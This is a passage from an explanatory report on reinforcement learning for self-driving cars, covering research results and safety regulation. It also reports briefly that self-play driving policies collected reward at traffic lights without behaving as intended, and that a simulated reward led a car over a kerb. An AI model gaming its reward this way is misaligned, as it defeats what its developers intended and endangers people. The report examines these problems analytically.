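| Imitation and RL | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest situations, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across the full set of situations, it had no advantage, and it drove a shorter distance. Some of the added safety may therefore come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

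The simulator also counted some failures unfairly, because other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react if the policy's car was in a different place from the human's. Collisions caused by this accounted for 15 of 40 sampled failures for the combined method and 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. The combined method may therefore be better than the table suggests, but the researchers tested it only in simulation.

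### How far to move from the imitated policy

Many later systems imitate first and use RL afterwards. Engineers keep a copy of the imitated policy, π<sub>ref</sub>, and penalise the new policy for moving away from it. *World Engine* (2026), a study by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and other institutions, maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\Big]$$

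*R* is the total reward for a drive and *o* is what the car observes. KL measures how far the new policy's probabilities are from the old ones and equals zero if they are the same. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one.

For a single decision with a short list of actions, this has an exact solution. The penalty for action *a* grows with the logarithm of π(*a*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*). At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so *r*(*a*) − β log[π(*a*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*)] must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives:

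$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose another car starts to move into the lane ahead. The policy trained by imitation nearly always keeps its speed because people do so in most similar-looking recordings, but in simulation this often ends in a crash.

| Action | Imitated policy | Reward | New policy, β = 1 | New policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.90 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
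| Brake | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

When β is 0.25, the calculation for braking is its weighted value, 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, divided by the sum of the three weighted values, 0.111. When β is 1, the car still keeps its speed about three times out of four, although braking has the highest reward.

Engineers may accept this caution because the reward or the simulator can be wrong. For example, if the simulated drivers behind the car always stop in time, the policy can learn to brake too hard. The simulator's error changes the policy's behaviour more when β is low.

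The formula also makes new manoeuvres hard to learn. If the imitated policy takes one action almost always and another with a probability of one in a million, the rare action becomes equally likely only when its reward is about 13.8 points higher with a β of 1, or 3.5 points higher with a β of 0.25. RL post-training of this kind mostly changes how often a policy uses manoeuvres it has already learned from people.

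### Practising near-accidents

*World Engine* first searches the recordings for situations the imitated policy can't handle. It gives the policy each recorded scene and simulates the policy's planned path among the recorded traffic. It selects the scene for practice if the path hits something or leaves the road. In an experiment with nuPlan, a public collection of driving recordings, it selected 5,340 scenes, about a tenth of those searched.

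Suppose one of them shows a car cutting in. The software rebuilds the scene with *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents surfaces as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs that it can draw from any viewpoint. Each moving vehicle has its own blobs, so the software can move it separately from the road and buildings. The VISTA simulator could show a recorded street from a new position, but this software can also change what the other car does.

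A second network then generates variations of the traffic. One method picks one of the road users nearest to the policy's car and gives it a destination within a metre or two of where that car is heading. The road user then often cuts in front of the car, so a single recorded scene can become hundreds of different near-accidents.

The policy practises in these scenes and receives a reward for each step:

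$$r = r_{\text{col}} \times r_{\text{road}} \times \frac{5p + 5s + 2c}{12}$$

Here *p* is progress along the route, from 0 to 1. The term *s* is 1 if the car is more than a second from any predicted collision, and *c* is 1 if the ride is comfortable; each is otherwise 0. The first two factors are normally 1. An at-fault collision with a moving road user, or leaving the road, sets one of them to 0, which makes the whole reward 0. A single collision with a stationary object halves the reward.

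A car with 60% progress and a safe, comfortable ride scores 10/12, or 0.83. A stationary car in no immediate danger of being hit scores 7/12, or 0.58. When a gap looks risky, waiting can therefore score better than trying to use it. The researchers gave progress and distance from danger equal weight partly to avoid policies that stop indefinitely.

They also mixed ordinary recordings into the training, so that practising near-accidents would not make the policy worse at everyday driving.

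### Safer or just slower?

The team tested the nuPlan policies in 288 scenes where a policy was likely to fail. Each test lasted four seconds and counted as a success if the car stayed on the road without a collision. The progress score compares the car's progress with a human's.

| Training after imitation | Success rate | Progress score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
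| More imitation, rare recordings | 74.51% | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| RL, common recordings | 69.63% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| RL, rare recordings | 73.35% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| RL, replays of synthetic scenes | 87.20% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| RL, closed-loop driving without generated traffic | 77.96% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| RL, full *World Engine* method | 88.89% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full method raised the success rate from 73.66% to 88.89%, reducing failures from 76 to about 32. Training on replays of synthetic scenes did almost as well by this measure, but the progress score fell by 30%. In a four-second test, a car can avoid many collisions by covering less distance, so success rates alone would have made the policy trained on replays look second best.

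The full method kept progress at about its original level. But the version without generated traffic made more progress, so adding dangerous traffic also made the policy more cautious.

Extra training alone does not explain the improvement, because more imitation on rare recordings barely changed the success rate. The gain may not fully carry over outside the simulator, however. The policy was trained with reinforcement learning and tested in the same simulator, so it may have adapted to the simulator's flaws as well as to traffic.

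The researchers also compared post-training with collecting more recordings. A policy that imitated about 50,000 scenes and was then post-trained with *World Engine* did better than one trained by imitation alone on about 103,000. They estimate that imitation alone would need 10 to 14 times as much data to match the gain in closed-loop driving, but the estimate extends the trend far beyond the amounts they tested.

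### Huawei's simulations

The team then applied the method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which the company has installed in over a million vehicles. The base policy imitated about 80,000 hours of driving from more than 100 Chinese cities. For post-training, the team combined a million short clips generated by *World Engine* with five million clips of ordinary driving.

Huawei tested both policies in simulation on the computer used in its production cars. The simulator sent artificial sensor data to that computer and moved the simulated car according to its output.

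| Situations | Number of tests | Type of failure | Change after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collisions with the car cutting in | −45.5% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Close approaches | −13.4% |
| Other rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at intersections | −24.1% |
| Other rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with stationary objects | −20.0% |
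| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving objects | −13.2% |

The improvement in ordinary driving is encouraging, because a policy trained on emergencies could easily start braking for no reason. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of collisions. A 45.5% drop might be luck if collisions fell from 11 to 6, but almost certainly would not be if they fell from 110 to 60.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the collision rate fell by 45.5% in rare cut-ins and that the other collision rates in the table fell by 13 to 24%. On the project's web page, they incorrectly present 45.5% as the fall in the overall collision rate.

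### Why 200 kilometres is too short

The post-trained policy also drove an AITO M9, a production car in development mode, for about 200 km in Shanghai. The car covered a 65 km route of motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a 70 km route of town and residential roads once at night. The post-trained policy had no disengagements, while the base policy had one over the same distance, when another car began to merge and the policy tried to accelerate. The other driver had to abandon the lane change.

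This is good evidence that the post-trained policy can drive a real car in traffic. It is very weak evidence that RL made it safer. If disengagements happen at random at a rate of *f* per kilometre, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is *e*<sup>−*fn*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$e^{-fn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

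Under the *rule of three*, a policy that has driven *n* kilometres without a disengagement could still have a rate of up to 3/*n* per kilometre, at 95% confidence. For 200 km, that is one disengagement every 67 km. The test can't rule out that the new policy disengages three times as often as the base policy appeared to.

The base policy's rate is just as uncertain because it is based on one disengagement. If the two policies were equally good, a single disengagement in 400 km of driving would be equally likely under either, so the result would favour the new policy half the time by chance.

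The new policy would need to drive 600 km without a disengagement to show that its rate was below one per 200 km. If the base policy's true rate were one per 2,000 km, the new policy would need 6,000 km. Testing both policies in the same recreated situations, as Huawei did in simulation, takes far less driving but depends on the simulator being accurate.

*World Engine* can only rebuild dangers that appear in some form in the recordings, and its simulated pedestrians and cyclists are less realistic than its cars. Several rounds of post-training also tended to make the small nuPlan policy unstable. The researchers suspect that it had too few parameters to learn each correction without disrupting what it had already learned.

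### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo has by far the most driving experience of the companies that describe using RL. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that Waymo uses RL in a simulator to train its driving software, the Driver. A separate model, the Critic, evaluates how the Driver drives.

Waymo also learns from its cars' trips. The Critic searches the recordings for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. It then tests the new version in simulation and puts it on the road only after a safety review. Large models do much of the learning but are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to copy them.

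A separate onboard program checks each planned path and can block it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that this program enforces physical limits and traffic laws and uses AI techniques "like Reinforcement Learning", so it is more complicated than a failsafe wrapper.

Simulated traffic has to be realistic for this kind of training to work. Peng, Luo and colleagues used RL to fine-tune models of other road users, which then collided less often in Waymo's public simulation benchmark (*Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*). Waymo (2026) also introduced a world model that generates camera and lidar data for rare events, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way.

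Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles (320 million km) without a human driver by August 2026. This is strong evidence that a company can use RL in training and still put its cars on public roads without safety drivers, although it does not show how much RL helps. Waymo claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that result reflects the whole system, including its lidar, maps and safety checks. Neither of the two posts about its AI methods compares the Driver with a version trained without RL.

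### Choosing between human-like plans

RL has a smaller role at the robotics company Nuro. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh et al., 2024) describes a system in which imitation models and hand-written rules propose several paths, and an RL policy chooses one.

The system estimates the future reward and future risk of each path. It removes every path whose risk is over a limit and chooses from the rest. If all the paths are too risky, a second policy, trained to reduce risk, chooses instead. This resembles the mask for speed limits on Interstate 24, except that it relies on a learned estimate, which can be wrong.

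The policy can only choose among paths proposed by another part of the system, so it can't invent a strange manoeuvre or find a good path outside those proposals. Adding paths from hand-written rules to those from imitation significantly improved progress in Nuro's own simulator.

In simulation, the system collided less often than one trained by imitation alone, though in a public simulator it left the road slightly more often. Nuro then let it control a car on the road. In one clip, the car avoids getting stuck in the middle of a T-junction when there is no room beyond it. In another, it creeps forward before crossing a road where the traffic does not stop. These few selected clips show that the policy worked in a real vehicle, but not how often it fails.

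### NVIDIA's tools for other developers

NVIDIA publishes driving models and training software for other companies to use. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that produces written reasoning as well as a planned path. NVIDIA refined it with RL, tested it in closed-loop simulation and demonstrated it in a real vehicle.

In 2026, NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model with 32 billion parameters that has also had RL post-training. The company suggests using it as a teacher for smaller models that can run in a car. A car might therefore benefit from RL even if its own network was never trained with it.

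The same announcement introduced AlpaGym, free software for closed-loop RL. A developer supplies a driving model and a reward, and AlpaGym runs the model in reconstructed scenes and updates it. As a simple first reward, NVIDIA suggests:

$$R = \text{progress} - 10\,[\text{collision}] - 5\,[\text{off road}] - 0.01 \times \text{distance from the recorded path}$$

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If progress runs from 0 to 1 and we ignore the small last term, a policy that always finishes its route but crashes in 9% of attempts averages 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is better than the 0 a parked car would get. By the test that Knox and colleagues used, the crash penalty is far too small for a finished system. NVIDIA presents the formula as a starting point and tells developers to add terms for the failures they observe.

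AlpaGym's standard algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The policy drives the same scene several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely.

| Four attempts at one scene | Rewards | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
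| Fourth attempt crashes | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, −9.1 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.53, −1.73 |

The algorithm discourages the slowest attempt in the first group, but in the second it encourages that attempt almost as much as the fastest one, because the crash outweighs every other difference. A policy that still crashes often will therefore mostly learn to avoid crashes, and can learn to make better progress later.

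NVIDIA's guide explains how to run this training and test the result in simulation, but gives no results from the road.

### Claims that need care

Training in a simulator can also use imitation instead of RL. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes how comma.ai trains a policy that drives in a simulator built from recordings of human driving. For each position the car reaches, the simulator supplies the correct action for the policy to copy, which is closer to DAgger than to RL. The work led to driver-assistance products used on real roads, although the method controlled only the steering.

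Among Chinese developers, the evidence is much weaker for the ride-hailing company DiDi than for Huawei. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) describes work that Zhou did as an intern at DiDi. An imitation policy can score well by continuing whatever the car was already doing, as Wayve found in 2019. To expose this, Zhou's team kept the first second of each recording and changed the destination, so the policy might have to turn left where the human had driven straight on. A policy that combined imitation with RL adapted better than one trained by imitation alone. The tests took place in simulation, and an internship project is not evidence of what DiDi's cars use.

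It is harder to assess how much RL improves driving at Tesla and Mobileye, because neither company appears to have published a road test comparing the same car with and without it. Lu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua as an example of a learned planner with a layer of fixed safety rules, but that paper is too old to show how Mobileye trains its current systems.

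### Apple's policy without human examples

Apple's researchers used no imitation. Their system, Gigaflow, learned by *self-play*, meaning that copies of the same policy controlled all the simulated road users. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that self-play is attractive because the traffic improves along with the policy, so the policy faces harder situations without anyone having to design them.

According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Gigaflow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. *SHRED* (2026) reports that a single policy controlled vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, all of which moved according to the same simplified vehicle model. The maps were synthetic. Gigaflow is evidence that a policy can learn to drive in simulation without human examples, but not that it can drive a real car.

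Copies of one policy may also learn to cooperate in ways that people don't. Suppose two cars approach a narrow gap, and the policy has learned that the slower car always gives way. A car can then go first by speeding up, but this fails if the other driver is a human who also speeds up.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested for this problem by training policies for 100 billion steps of self-play, then putting them in traffic made up of copies of themselves and in traffic that followed a fixed formula. More training did not close the gap in collision rates between the two kinds of traffic. Gigaflow reduced the problem by varying the reward weights during training, which produced a mixture of driving styles. For example, a car with a small penalty for discomfort might brake late, while one with a large penalty would slow down early.

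*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a team's work on a self-play policy for Tartu, Estonia. The team's policies did worse than Gigaflow on two simulation benchmarks. They relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, ignored stop signs and collected reward at traffic lights without behaving as intended. However, they nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through the team's test intersections without collisions. The researchers hoped to use such a policy in real traffic but had not yet done so.

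*SPACeR* (2025) tries to make policies trained through self-play drive more like people. A model trained on recordings of human driving estimates how likely a person would be to take each action, and the policy receives a higher reward for more likely actions.

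## What do safety standards and testing permits require of software that learns?

Companies that train driving policies with RL usually freeze them before the cars reach customers, and UN guidance on AI in vehicles favours the same approach. Under that guidance, a software update should not significantly change an approved function unless the manufacturer goes back for certification. The guidance is not binding and was written for cars on sale. In Britain, California and Germany, the rules for test cars with a safety driver mostly cover the driver, the vehicle and incident reports rather than changes to the software.

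| Type of rule | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering standards, such as ISO 26262 | Standards bodies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires them |
| Vehicle approval, such as UN Regulation No. 156 | Governments, often through agreements at the UN | Binding on manufacturers in countries that apply the rule |
| Testing permits and codes | National or state transport authorities | Permit conditions are binding; codes of practice are usually advisory |

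### What the engineering standards cover

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers *functional safety*, or protecting people from faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. The ratings for serious hazards run from A to D, and D requires the strictest design and testing. A steering system that could suddenly turn the wheels at motorway speed would be rated at or near D.

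When engineers change a safety-related part, they have to analyse what else the change affects and repeat the relevant checks. The 2018 edition has no separate procedure for a network that retrains itself, so they would have to use this same process for learning.

A policy can also drive badly when nothing is broken. The car that Osiński and colleagues tested drove over a kerb because its reward in simulation had favoured that path. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard as *safety of the intended functionality*. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they know about them and whether the car handles them safely. They then look for unknown dangerous situations and change the car so that it handles the known ones safely. This work continues after release, because customers' cars encounter situations engineers never thought of.

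Each update to a learned policy can undo part of this work. Suppose a policy brakes correctly in 500 test scenes with cyclists. Training it further on a difficult bend changes parameters that also affect how it reacts to cyclists. The updated policy may well pass the same tests, but someone has to check or have a good argument that the old results still apply. ISO 21448 has no clause saying this; it is an inference from how neural networks learn.

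ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. Its subjects include training data, the choice of AI technology, and how to derive safety requirements for a network. A company can use it to argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk.

The scope excludes the development of AI that is not part of the vehicle, although ISO suggests using the document as a reference where no other guidance exists. A simulator on a company's server therefore seems to fall outside the scope, while the policy it helps to train would fall inside once it is in the car. In Wayve's 2018 trial, the critic also ran on board. If a production car learned the same way, its training software might also have to meet the standard. The published scope neither permits nor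 bans changes to a network while the car is in use.

UL 4600, a standard from the US organisation UL Standards & Engagement, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The company chooses its own safety targets and must justify them, as the standard doesn't prescribe any, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres. The company must also keep the safety case up to date as the vehicle changes.

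For a car that learns on the road, the safety case would have to cover policies that do not exist yet. It could be based on fixed code around the policy, such as a failsafe wrapper that limits speed and keeps a minimum gap, so that the policy could change while the wrapper stayed the same. But the safety case would be only as strong as the wrapper, and the wrapper used for traffic smoothing could not have prevented every collision by itself.

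### When does an update need approval?

In much of the world, a manufacturer needs *type approval* before it can sell a car. An authority assesses a representative vehicle and the manufacturer's documents, and the approval covers every car of that type. Countries in a 1958 UN agreement can recognise each other's approvals. The US belongs to a different UN agreement and uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its cars meet the federal standards.

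UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates under the 1958 agreement. A manufacturer must first have a certified system for managing updates. For each update, it then has to:

1. record which software the vehicle had before and will have afterwards;
2. assess whether the update affects an approved system, such as the steering or brakes;
3. go back to the approval authority before release if the change affects the approval;
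4. verify that the update works as intended;
5. protect the update from tampering and install it safely.

If an update sent over the mobile network fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

How the regulation applies to a car that updates itself is less clear. It defines a software update as a "package" used to upgrade software to a new version, including a change to configuration parameters. A narrow reading may exclude on-road learning, because nobody sends the car a package. It seems more sensible to include on-road learning, given the regulation's purpose, because a changed network can steer differently whether its new parameters came from a server or the car's own computer. Otherwise, a manufacturer could avoid approval by moving the training into the car.

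The details may also change. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that in September 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments on software identification and updates.

### UN guidance on learning during use

Governments have discussed this problem at the UN for several years. Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) proposed treating AI as ordinary software and a design feature of the product, with no design requirements of its own. Under that approach, a regulator would judge how the car drives, regardless of how its engineers trained it.

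Records of a 2022 meeting on the FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) show that the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, preferred AI software to be trained by supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with correct answers. It called this a conservative position. Taken literally, this preference would favour behaviour cloning over RL, even when all the trial and error happens in a simulator. An expert from OICA, the carmakers' international association, questioned the preference for supervised learning but agreed with the FIA about learning during use. He supported the working party's view that a new version of approved AI software needs approval under Regulation 156 before deployment. An expert from the UN's telecommunications agency said that AI software would have to be frozen and tested before deployment.

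These statements were made at a meeting and have no legal force. The closest thing to an official position is *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the world forum on vehicle rules. The document recommends that companies validate AI systems before deployment, and that updates from AI functions do not "significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification". An earlier draft was called a resolution, but the working party renamed it a "guidance document" because the text was still immature.

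The word "significantly" allows some learning. Learning how warm the driver likes the cabin doesn't change how a car steers, while relearning steering after every trip clearly does. Cases in between are harder to judge. For example, a seemingly harmless update that teaches a policy to leave a slightly larger gap in the rain might also affect how the car merges.

GlobalAutoRegs summarises a more explicit document on AI in vehicle safety systems but does not name the document's source. According to the summary, learning in regulated safety systems "does not occur as incremental training in the field". Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before releasing it under Regulation 156. This matches what companies such as Waymo say they do. But the quoted sentence describes how regulated systems work and does not ban anything, so it is weaker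 evidence of a legal prohibition than it first appears.

A UN expert group is now writing fuller guidance. UNECE's *AI*, the proposal to create the group, said that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions. The group's first draft, UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists risks at each stage of development, including poor traceability and gaps in monitoring after release. The draft takes some of its safety practices from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so these voluntary standards may gain influence with regulators without becoming law. The group has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

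In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested a different approach to the expert group, an AI management system that would cover a company's data, training, testing, control of changes and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this would avoid repeating the approval for each model update. An authority would audit how the company produces and checks its policies instead of assessing every new one. The company would still have to check each version itself, and the proposal does not include letting cars train themselves in traffic. But if regulators accepted the principle, a future rule could conceivably allow learning within limits that the authority had agreed in advance.

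The EU's AI Act of 2024 already contains something similar for other products. It allows certain high-risk systems to keep learning after sale, and changes the provider specified at the first assessment do not require a second one. Developers must also guard against *feedback loops*, in which a system's outputs distort the data it later learns from. A car that avoids right turns, for example, would collect little data on them and might never get better at making them. These rules do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, but the European Commission must take many of the Act's safety requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI.

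### New rules for automated driving

In June 2026, governments at the UN forum approved rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) called them the first global regulations for such systems. The rules have two versions with largely the same technical content, because different countries belong to the two UN agreements.

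UN Regulation No. 185 is a type-approval rule that countries in the 1958 agreement can use. Its legal process was still under way in late 2026, although *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes it as formally adopted in June. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls it a draft and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. A country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date.

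The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the US and China. It does not bind manufacturers directly. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to put it into effect through its own legal process.

The proposal for the global regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to have a safety management system and a safety case, to test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to monitor and report on its safety after release. According to the meeting records in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both sets of rules rely more on these measures than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

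This suits learned policies in one respect, because no short list of tests can cover everything a neural network might do. It is less helpful for a car that learns after every trip. Monitoring can show that last week's policy drove safely, but the car is now using a different one. A safety case could in principle cover a policy that changes within strict limits, though the company would have to show that the limits work. Japan wants further discussion of networks that handle the whole task from camera image to driving decision. In October 2026 it told the UN group that the decisions of such networks can be hard to trace, reproduce and investigate after an accident. On-road learning would make all three harder unless the car saved every version of its network.

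The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles, and the consolidated text dates from March 2026. The assessment includes the manufacturer's safety concept and management system, physical tests, the credibility of any simulator used as evidence, and reporting after release. An RL policy trained in simulation can therefore go through this process, but good simulator scores are not enough for approval.

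China published a binding national standard, GB 44721:2026, in July 2026. It applies to new types of automated vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The agency doesn't approve each new driving policy before release, but it can order a recall if a car has a safety defect, including one in its software.

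Driver assistance has separate rules because the person at the wheel is still responsible for driving. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. It requires manufacturers to identify the software and monitor how the system performs, so they must keep track of versions even though an attentive driver is present.

### Permission to test on public roads

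A prototype does not need the same approval as a car for sale, so on-road learning is more plausible in a test. The permitting authority mainly considers whether the test would put people at too much risk.

In Britain, a company doesn't need a general permit to test on public roads with a safety driver, but it must obey existing law, which includes having insurance and a roadworthy vehicle. The government's code of practice on automated vehicle trialling adds that a trained driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, must be ready and able to take control. It also recommends a safety case, a data recorder, and early contact with the police and road authorities. The code is advisory, but ignoring it could count against a company in court.

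The first version of the code, from 2015, was more specific about software. Testers were expected to record which version was running in each vehicle, and to test revisions on a bench or in simulation and then on a track before using them on public roads. The code was clearly written for software that engineers release in versions. If every training update counts as a revision, testers could not follow the code with a car that learns continuously on a public road.

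The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides a permit for automated passenger services, to address carrying passengers without a conventional driver. The permit can cover vehicles that already drive themselves and trials to develop such vehicles. The operator needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority, and a permit lasts at most five years. Wayve's supervised service in London runs under private hire licences instead.

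California requires separate Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. For tests with a driver, the company has to train its drivers and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The test driver must sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and be able to take over immediately.

Testers in California have had to report collisions within ten days and submit a yearly list of disengagements. In April 2025, the DMV proposed replacing the yearly list with more detailed reports of system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck in the road. Federal rules also require companies to report certain crashes, the most serious within five days.

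Disengagement counts are poorly suited to RL. In Wayve's best run, the car covered less than 200 metres over 11 training episodes. If the safety driver ended each one to prevent an accident, California's yearly report would have to include 11 disengagements, or 56 per kilometre. That rate would be terrible for a finished system, but it is to be expected in the first quarter of an hour of training a policy that starts with random parameters. Hard braking and system failures would be better measures of the danger, although a learning car might do badly on those too.

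There is also some doubt about which cars need a permit. California's testing rules apply to systems designed to do all the driving, at least in some conditions, and exclude those that need constant supervision. In 2016, Uber put cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit and argued that they were not autonomous because a person had to watch them. The DMV disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations. A company testing a lane-keeping policy might have a better case if it really intended to sell the system as driver assistance, but its case would be weak if the policy was an early step towards a robotaxi.

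Germany requires a testing permit from its Federal Motor Transport Authority. The vehicle may be used only for testing, and someone has to supervise it throughout. For functions meant to work without a driver, that supervisor must be physically present. The authority can attach conditions to a permit, so it could in principle limit the speed, the route or how much a policy may change during a test.

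| Place | Permission for supervised tests | Person responsible for taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No special permit; advisory code | Trained driver or operator, in the vehicle or remote |
| California | Permit from the DMV | Trained test driver in the driver's seat |
| Germany | Permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority | Driver, or supervisor present on site |

### What test drivers have to do

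SAE International, an engineering society, gives more detailed advice in its J3018 guidance on testing prototype automated vehicles. The guidance calls the person at the wheel an *in-vehicle fallback test driver* and covers how to select, train and supervise one. Companies should increase the difficulty gradually, so that drivers gain experience in simpler conditions before supervising a car in complex traffic. The guidance has no legal force by itself, but an authority or a court could use it to judge whether a company had been careful.

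Such experience is less useful when the policy changes every minute or two. An operator could reduce the problem by limiting the size of each update or running the new policy at low speed first. J3018 was not written specifically for cars that learn during a drive, so these precautions are inferences from its general approach.

Test drivers must also obey ordinary traffic law. In Britain, they must hold the right licence and may not use a handheld phone, even when the automation is steering. The Tempe crash showed why a company also needs to check that its drivers are watching the road.

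### The 2018 car under today's rules

If a British company repeated Wayve's trial with the same method, the policy would change up to ten times in about 15 minutes, between the 11 training episodes. The table shows how the company's duties would depend on where it ran the trial. "Explicit" means that a law, code or guidance document states the duty, and "inference" means that applying the duty to a car that learns requires interpretation.

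| Setting | What the company would have to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Private road | Protect the safety driver and bystanders as far as reasonably practicable | Explicit: Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 |
| Private road | Allow for exploration noise and sudden changes in behaviour when assessing the risk | Inference from the same duty |
| Public road | Insure the car and keep it roadworthy | Explicit: road traffic law |
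| Public road | Have a trained person ready to take over | Explicit: trialling code, advisory |
| Public road | Save and label the policy after each episode | Inference from the 2015 code on software records |
| Public road | Test each new policy off the road before the next episode | Inference from the 2015 code on revisions |
| Car sold to customers | Assess whether each change affects an approved system | Explicit for updates under Regulation 156; inference for learning on board |
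| Car sold to customers | Return for certification before a significant change | Explicit: UN guidance, not binding |
| Car sold to customers | Make sure that every car still matches the approved type | Explicit as a general duty; inference for learning on board |

Traffic law might apply even on the private road used in the 2018 trial. British traffic law covers any road to which the public has access, whoever owns it, and other drivers sometimes wanted to use this one. If they were neighbours with permission, their use might not have counted as public access. If anyone could drive through, the company would probably have needed insurance and would have been subject to the law on dangerous driving. A gate that kept the public out would settle the question.

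On a public road, testing each new policy is the hardest step to reconcile with the 2018 method. Wayve's software needed a pause of about 25 seconds for each update. An automatic check in simulation might fit into a similar pause, but a track test would not. The company could instead update the policy overnight and test it in the morning, but then the car would no longer learn on the road.

If cars on sale each learned separately, they would also diverge from one another, a problem that a single test vehicle does not have. If a manufacturer sold 1,000 identical cars and each updated its policy after every trip, there would be 1,000 different policies once every car had made a trip, and none would be the approved one. The authority approved the vehicle type on the assumption that the test car represented the others, which would no longer be true. The manufacturer could avoid this by training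 one policy centrally and releasing it as an ordinary update.

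## Why do companies keep reinforcement learning off public roads?

Legal limits are only part of the reason, because the rules for supervised tests don't prohibit cars from learning as they drive. Several developers have explained why they train in simulation, but they rarely say why their cars don't also learn on the road, so part of what follows is inference.

### Interventions become rare

Kendall and colleagues gave one reason in 2018, warning that the training signal would weaken as the car improved. Suppose 100 cars each drive 300 km a day. If the safety drivers take over once per kilometre, the software gets 30,000 interventions a day to learn from. Once the car needs help only every 10,000 km, it gets three. Those three might have unrelated causes, such as a fallen branch, a faded lane marking and a nervous safety driver, so the software would have little chance of finding a pattern.

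Engineers would also struggle to tell whether the learning was working. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, give a formula for the distance *n* needed to show that a failure rate is lower than a known benchmark:

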